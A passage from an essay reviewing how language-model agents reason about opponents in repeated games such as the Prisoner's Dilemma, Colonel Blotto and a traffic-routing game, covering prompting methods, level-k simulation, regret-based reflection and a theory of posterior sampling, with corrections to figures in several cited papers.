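| Bargaining | 49–88% | under 3% | 0 of 10 |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 4 of 9 |

The last column suggests a different explanation for most of the drop. The program that generated the past moves added random variation, but the scoring assumed an opponent without any. The formula behind the moves can be used to calculate what a player should really have done.

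In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12 points, or each gets 6 if they tie. A level-3 opponent bids 3 about 63% of the time and usually bids more otherwise. The answer scored as correct is a bid of 4, which earns about 5.0 points on average, but a bid of 5 earns about 5.9 because it also beats the opponent's bids of 4. At nearly every opponent level, the best bid is one higher than the scored answer. The models' bids were within one level of the scored answer in 78% to 90% of trials, so the models may have been inferring the opponent's behavior well from its past bids.

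The same problem affects an apparent gap between the models' predictions and their choices. In the game of asking for points, the models correctly predicted that a level-9 opponent would ask for 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50. Asking for 70 was the better choice because it earns 70 points for certain. Asking for 50 would have earned about 68 on average, since the opponent asked for 52 only about 76% of the time.

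This explanation fits the ring game less well, because the models gave the answer scored as correct more often than they would have by best-responding to the noisy moves.

### When the familiar game changes

A model could also play well because it has read about the game. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating new games for this kind of test, partly because models may soon master the standard ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) instead alters two famous games. "Counterfactual" here refers to a game with changed rules or names, not to hypothetical changes in past play.

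In the unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 1. One change renamed the moves. Another raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 6 and cut the lone defector's to 4, so that cooperating became the best response to a cooperator.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated with copies of themselves in all 16 rounds of the ordinary game, earning 64 points each. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mostly defected and averaged between 27 and 39 points. In an altered game, the cooperative models nearly always earned 96 points, while R1 usually earned between 30 and 50.

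The paper labels that table as the version with only the names changed. The label must be wrong, because two copies can't both earn 96 under the original payoffs. The totals fit the changed payoffs, so the table can't show the effect of renaming alone. Georgousis and colleagues say in the text that renaming had little effect on the stronger models but made Mistral Large less consistent.

A model could score a perfect 96 without noticing the new payoffs. The cooperative models cooperated in every round of both games, as they would have if they had ignored the payoffs. R1's low score is just as hard to interpret, because defecting is still the best response to a copy that defects.

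The change to rock-paper-scissors is more revealing. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stakes when rock meets paper. In the new equilibrium, a player chooses scissors three fifths of the time, and rock and paper one fifth each. Many models kept playing all three about equally often. An opponent who always played paper against them would win 16 points on average over the 24 rounds.

Two copies that both play this way still average zero, as they would in equilibrium, so the mistake doesn't show in their scores. In equilibrium, players shift towards the one move that isn't part of the high-stakes match. Georgousis and colleagues also expected the opposite, that a sensible player would shift towards the moves with higher rewards.

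### Why the answers differ

Stronger models have the clearest advantage against an opponent that follows a fixed pattern, because they can find the pattern in a full record of its actions, and the pattern doesn't change once they do. The advantage shrinks when the opponent reacts to them. One-shot tests that give the model the opponent's level leave out the hardest part, which is inferring what the opponent is doing from its past actions.

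GPT 5.1 beats a bot because it reasons better than the bot, but on a road where every driver is a copy of GPT 5.1, none would have that advantage. The two-player results don't suggest that stronger models would avoid the crowding that can happen when many drivers act on the same forecast.

Differences between open-weight and frontier models partly reflect whether the models answered immediately or reasoned first. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open-weight model, outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all four of Zhang and Sarkar's games when the prompt gave the opponent's level.

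Models can also be easy to predict, even if they predict others well. In the one-shot games, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that when a game's equilibrium required random choices, models picked the same one or two actions nearly every time. This weakness persists in late 2026. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to a model's past choices earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium. When the models could use a randomising tool, the opponent gained at most 14%.

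Nobody appears to have rerun the rock-paper-scissors comparison with people, the belief tests or the altered games on the strongest models of late 2026. The comparison with people and the belief tests used models from 2025, and the newest models in the altered games were versions of Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence that drivers with full transcripts keep switching roads still comes from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

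## Can the errors be reduced by changing what agents see or are asked?

Some remedies change the record that an agent reads. In the traffic game, summaries and calculated regret helped, and hiding the others' choices usually helped too. In the matrix games, writing a belief about the opponent into the prompt did not reliably raise payoffs. Most other proposals leave the record unchanged and add steps between reading it and choosing a move.

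### Asking for a prediction first

The simplest extra step is to ask the agent what the other player will do. Akata, Schulz and colleagues added this question in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), after GPT-4, a 2023 model, failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. As before, a match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other. The partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in only five. Changing the labels, cover stories and payoffs didn't fix this.

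However, GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When the researchers asked what its partner would do next, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they presented the game as one between two other players. They then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5 and matched its partner in eight rounds out of ten. This raised its total from 50 points to 71, compared with 85 for perfect turn-taking.

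The published rates are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if each pair played a single ten-round game, so small differences between pairs mean little. An experiment with 195 people provides stronger evidence. People scored about 0.74 points more per round in the Battle of the Sexes when their GPT-4 partner predicted their move before choosing its own, but their scores hardly changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

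Predicting first also made GPT-4 more likely to go along with its partner's choice. Against an ordinary copy of GPT-4 that kept choosing its own favourite option, the predicting version went along almost every time and earned roughly 63 points to its partner's 90. When both copies predicted first, they chose the same option in every round, compared with six in ten rounds for two ordinary copies. But that option was always the first player's favourite, so the first player earned 100 points and the other 70.

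Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, never forgave a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. It started cooperating again when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Cooperating with this partner raises the two players' combined earnings from 10 points a round to 16, but it lowers GPT-4's own earnings from 10 to 8 and so increases its regret.

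### Simulating each opponent

A model that predicts five people's moves in one breath may not think hard about any of them. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, give each opponent a separate simulation:

1. For each opponent, the program opens a new session with the model, shows it the situation and that opponent's past moves, and asks for a move.
2. The program puts all these predicted moves into the agent's own prompt and asks it to choose.

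The paper calls this K = 2, which corresponds to level 1 in level-k reasoning because the simulated opponents don't predict what anyone else will do. At K = 3, each simulated opponent first simulates all the other players.

GPT-4 played two five-player games. One was the guessing game described earlier, with a target of 0.8 times the average. The other was an auction in which residents of a town in drought bid each day for enough water for one person. Each starts with 8 health points, and a drink restores 2. A resident loses 1 point on the first day without water, 2 on the second day in a row, and so on. If the highest bids tie, nobody drinks.

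One player used the method listed in the table, and its four opponents shared a single method. The results for play are averages over seven kinds of opponent, except in the fourth column. The last column gives the number of tokens used, since users usually pay by the token.

| Method | Guessing rounds won | Days survived, out of 10 | Days survived when all five use it | Tokens per guessing game |
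|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 16% | 6.5 | 5.9 | 15,000 |
| Chain of thought | 42% | 7.4 | 6.5 | 25,000 |
| Predict first | 40% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 32,000 |
| Criticise and revise own answer | 37% | 7.7 | 8.2 | 152,000 |
| K-Level Reasoning, K = 2 | 65% | 9.0 | 6.8 | 125,000 |

(The paper's main table prints 32% for chain of thought, but the results in that column average 42%, the figure the paper gives elsewhere.)

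Predicting first did no better than ordinary chain of thought in either game, and in the auction it did slightly worse than answering directly. So its success in the Battle of the Sexes doesn't generalise very far. Riemer and colleagues got mixed results from showing models their own predictions, which supports the same conclusion.

K-Level Reasoning did far better than the other methods, and from the first round onward its predictions in the guessing game were more accurate than those of the predict-first agents. This was partly because the opponents were also GPT-4, so the model was in effect simulating itself. Against programmed opponents in the guessing game, it still raised GPT-4's share of wins from 26% to 65%. The gain was smaller for GPT-3.5, from 18% to 35%, and smallest for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, from 13% to 18%, presumably because weaker models are worse at simulating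 opponents.

Much of the advantage in the auction comes at the other players' expense. A resident who goes four days without water loses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points, more than the 8 they started with. Only four people can have drunk by then, so at least one of the five must die by the fourth day however well they all bid. When everybody used K-Level Reasoning, the player survived an average of 6.8 days, less than when everybody criticised and revised their own answers. Each average covers only ten games, so the order could easily change.

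In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players did worse when both reasoned more deeply. Two agents that answered directly cooperated in all ten games, while two agents at K = 3 defected in all ten. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe this as getting closer to the Nash equilibrium, but both players earn less at that equilibrium than when they both cooperate.

Choosing the right depth is also a problem, because it depends on how deeply the opponents reason, and the algorithm has no step for working that out. Against opponents at K = 2, moving from K = 2 to K = 3 raised the player's share of guessing rounds won from 52% to 60% and its survival in the auction from 6.8 days to 8.3. Against opponents that answered directly, the extra level made no improvement in the auction and lowered the share of guessing rounds won from 82% to 77%.

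The number of model calls per decision grows quickly with depth. With five players, each decision takes 5 calls at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3. With the eighteen drivers of the traffic game, it would take 18 calls at K = 2 and 307 at K = 3, although a program could make far fewer than 307 by storing and reusing predictions.

*EpiAgent* (October 2026) reverses the order by having the model choose its action first. The model is then given that action in a prompt and told to predict the opponent's "most likely move to your chosen action". This makes sense if the players take turns, but in the traffic game the other drivers don't see the choice until the round is over, so they can't respond to it.

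### Letting a program find the best response

K-Level Reasoning still relies on the model for the last step, finding a good reply to the moves it predicted, and many models fail at this. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the step to an ordinary program. Llama-2 70B proposes moves, and the program plays them against each other and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

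One test game was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among three battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Of the 45 ways to divide the troops, the model on its own favoured 13, and 12 of those were easy to beat. The two it chose most often put all the troops on one battlefield, so they could never win.

The program improves on this in rounds called levels. At each level, it draws some moves from the previous level's strategy and asks the model for a reply to each. It then repeatedly plays all the replies against further draws from that strategy. The more often a reply does best, the more often the new strategy uses it.

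This version never settled, but kept cycling through three strategies, each of which beat the previous one but could lose to the one before that. Cournot adjustment causes the same problem on the two roads. An opponent who knew the final strategy could have won every time.

A second version, adapted from fictitious play, looks for replies to all the earlier levels at once, weighted equally. It settled after five levels, and an opponent who knew the strategy could win only 0.22 points a game on average, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A third version calculates the Nash equilibrium of the moves collected so far and prompts the model for a reply to that equilibrium. It took 22 levels to reach a similar result, 0.27. But in an auction where everyone pays their bid, it was much harder to exploit than the fictitious-play version.

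Kempinski and colleagues prove that a simplified form of the third version eventually finds the equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every possible move, because the program can solve the whole game once all the moves have been suggested. A random number generator would also meet that condition, so the proof doesn't show how much the language model contributes. This game has only 45 moves, so the program could have listed them all and solved it at the start. The model's suggestions are therefore useful mainly in games with too many moves to list.

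These methods also don't use a real opponent's history. They simulate play against an earlier version of the agent's own strategy. That can make an agent hard to beat, but it won't help the agent notice that an opponent always plays Rock. The agent does this work only once, though, and can then use the finished strategy in every round. The number of model calls is the number of levels times the number of replies requested at each level, and the scoring is arithmetic that takes little compute.

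For an agent that does have a belief about its opponent, the program could be much simpler. It would weight each action's payoffs by that belief and pick the action with the larger total. In the matrix games, this calculation would have recovered nearly all of the payoff that Llama 3.1 lost. But it used beliefs decoded from inside the model, which users of a company's chatbot can't read.

### Replacing a strategy that stops working

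Even a good best response goes stale if the opponent changes. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, try to deal with this through a system they call the Reflective Hypothetical Mind. It has three modules:

- **Hypotheses about the opponent.** The model writes down possible strategies, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". In each round, the three best ones predict the opponent's next move.
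- **Self-reflection.** After each round, the system calculates the agent's regret, holding the opponent's move fixed.
- **Policy adaptation.** The system scores possible strategies by their expected payoff against the predicted moves, minus a penalty for regret. It keeps the current strategy while that is working and otherwise switches or asks the model for a new one.

Each hypothesis has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

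New V = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system trusts a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row. A single mistake then lowers V to 0.4 or less, and the system stops trusting the hypothesis.

That rule works well for opponents that follow a pattern exactly but badly for random ones. If an opponent plays A 63% of the time, the best possible prediction is A every time, but the value of that hypothesis will hover around 0.26. The hypothesis would need to be right about 85% of the time to average 0.7.

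Liu and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4o in four games of 10 to 30 rounds, five times each. They compared it with GPT-4o alone, a system that only reflects, and an earlier system that only forms hypotheses. The full system earned the most in rock-paper-scissors, although the hypothesis-only system did about as well when the opponent always made the same move. The full system also did best against most opponents in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o alone did better against three of the six opponents, including grim trigger.

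The full system also led in Colonel Blotto, and its lead grew with the number of troops. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the system can handle a huge number of choices. Each player had at most 28 allocations to choose from, but the paper reports up to 784 because it counts pairs of allocations, one from each player.

They say the reflection module got the agent out of endless mutual defection against tit-for-tat, but by their own formula it can't have. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 4 points less than defecting if the opponent cooperates and 2 less if the opponent defects, so regret for a single round always favours defection. Something else must have restored cooperation, perhaps the new strategies the model suggested after reviewing the earlier rounds.

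The system needs three predictions from the model every round, on top of the calls that write hypotheses and choose a move. It isn't known whether two agents could both use it. Liu and colleagues tested it against fixed programs and prompted language models, and their proof of convergence assumes that the opponent's strategy doesn't change, but an opponent running the same system would keep changing its strategy.

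### "Reasonably reasoning" agents

In a theory from March 2026, Kang asks whether ordinary language-model agents will reach a Nash equilibrium without special training when all of them are learning. Training is another possible remedy, and *Beyond Successful Play* mentions recent attempts that use supervised and reinforcement learning. Kang objects that competing companies won't all train their agents in the same way.

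Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two conditions. The first, Bayesian learning, requires the agent to start with probabilities for the strategies that the others might follow and revise them by Bayes' theorem. The agent must also have given a nonzero probability to everything that actually happens. The second, eventual best response, requires that for any margin of error, however small, the agent's plan for the rest of the game eventually stays within that margin of the best plan, judged by its own beliefs.

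An opponent who is also learning still has a strategy that an agent can try to learn. The opponent's learning rule is itself a strategy, since it assigns a move to every possible history, and it can stay the same while the opponent's moves keep changing.

Language models choose their replies partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they calculate an exact best response. Instead, the agent draws one strategy at random from its current beliefs about the opponent and plays the best response to that one. This is called posterior sampling. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the expected loss from doing this is at most:

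1 − Σ p², summed over the possible strategies

Here p is the probability that the agent gives to each strategy, and the expression is the chance that two independent draws would differ. If the agent is split evenly between two strategies, it could lose up to 0.5. At 90% to 10% the limit is 0.18, and at 99% to 1% it is 0.02. The possible loss from drawing at random therefore approaches zero as the agent becomes more certain.

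If every agent meets both conditions, then with probability 1 play eventually becomes, and stays, very close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result covers only the rounds that actually take place, so agents can still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made. It also doesn't determine how long this takes or which equilibrium play ends up near.

The theorem allows a bad outcome. The agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for constant defection never tries cooperating, so it predicts every round correctly. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

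The version of the theorem for posterior sampling excludes this case only by assuming that the record eventually distinguishes between any strategies that would call for different plans. A long run of mutual defection doesn't distinguish between these two strategies.

Agents that predict only the next move get a weaker guarantee. Kang shows that if they all learn to predict correctly, their moves in each round will eventually form an equilibrium of that round considered on its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection, which is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

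### What the simulations leave out

Kang's experiments used five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Qwen 3.5-27B planners, which used posterior sampling, cooperated, but the predict-then-act agents didn't. The other games were the Battle of the Sexes, one about shops' price promotions, one about a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and one about a seller who may pass off poor goods as good ones. The table shows how often the agents followed a particular cooperative pattern in rounds 190 to 200. In the last two columns, the agents didn't know the payoffs and had to learn them from noisy results.

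| Game | Predict next move, payoffs known | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | Predict next move, payoffs unknown | Posterior sampling, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99.5% | 15% | 73% |
| Price promotions | 0% | 100% | 4% | 76% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 99.5% | 5% | 79% |
| Seller and buyer | 0% | 100% | 5% | 75% |

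These differences are large, and both players used the method, an arrangement few of the other experiments tried. But the agents had a lot of help in every game. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were given a hint to expect cooperation and, for posterior sampling, a menu of strategies and a built-in simulation. In the version with unknown payoffs, the agents' list of possible payoffs was centred on the true ones. Kang also switched off the model's usual reasoning for the baseline that chose a move directly, so the results don't show how well the same model would have done just by thinking for longer.

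The menu of strategies matters most for the learning condition. It contained only strategies without randomness and left out ones that were too similar, so one move that doesn't fit a wrong strategy is enough to rule it out. Most opponents are harder to identify, and the agent has to combine weak evidence over many rounds. In games like these, Sobotka and colleagues found that models get worse at updating as play goes on.

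Suppose an opponent plays A with probability 0.63, and the agent has to rule out a type that plays A with probability 0.28. Each round moves the log odds towards the truth by about 0.26 on average. An ideal reasoner who starts at 50% will typically need about 17 rounds to reach 99%. A reasoner who always updates by half the correct amount needs about 35, but the theory still holds.

If the reaction itself fades, to half of the correct change in round 2, a third in round 3, a quarter in round 4, and so on, the agent will still get to 99%, but only after roughly 20 million rounds. If the reaction fades faster than that, the agent may never get there. The measurements show reactions weakening over a few dozen rounds at most, which is too few to tell which of these paths the models are on. They also come from different models than the one Kang used. The theorem only describes what happens eventually,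 and an agent in a 200-round game could still be far from that point.

Consistent mistakes would be worse than slow learning, because more rounds won't fix an agent whose predictions are moving in the wrong direction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the small DeepSeek model gave tit-for-tat less probability as the game went on.

### If every driver used the same remedy

None of these researchers tried their methods on a road with many drivers. We can still work out roughly what would happen there.

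The driver in the earlier example correctly expected others to leave the crowded road, but left with them. Learning to act on that prediction by staying helps if only that driver does it. But if fifteen drivers are on the road and all make the same prediction and act on it, they all stay, the prediction is wrong, and each earns 40 points.

K-Level Reasoning would make the swings between roads larger. Suppose each driver simulates the other 17, and each simulated driver takes the upper road with probability 0.6. About 80% of the simulations will show a majority on the upper road, so about 80% of the real drivers will take the lower one. This is more lopsided than the original 60% lean toward the upper road, and it takes eighteen times as many calls. The reflection module has a similar weakness, because every driver on the crowded road has the same regret and gets the same push to leave.

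If the drivers are exact copies with no randomness, predicting only the next move leads to the El Farol problem. Their shared forecast is always wrong because they all act on it. The guarantee for predict-then-act agents requires that they learn to predict correctly, so it does not apply to these drivers.

Posterior sampling would help only while the drivers are unsure what the others will do. If each driver thinks a rush to the upper road is as likely as a rush to the lower, their random draws will send about half of them each way. Once the shared history convinces them all of the same thing, they will all draw the same strategy and take the same road.

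Calculating the equilibrium with a program works better. If the two roads are identical and all drivers follow the same rule, the equilibrium is for each driver to toss a coin, which leaves far less regret than the swings did. A game this simple doesn't require a language model. To split more evenly than coin tosses do, the drivers would have to stop switching once the roads were nearly balanced. A prompt that made the forty commuters reluctant to change their habits had roughly this effect, and it is also the easiest of these remedies to apply.
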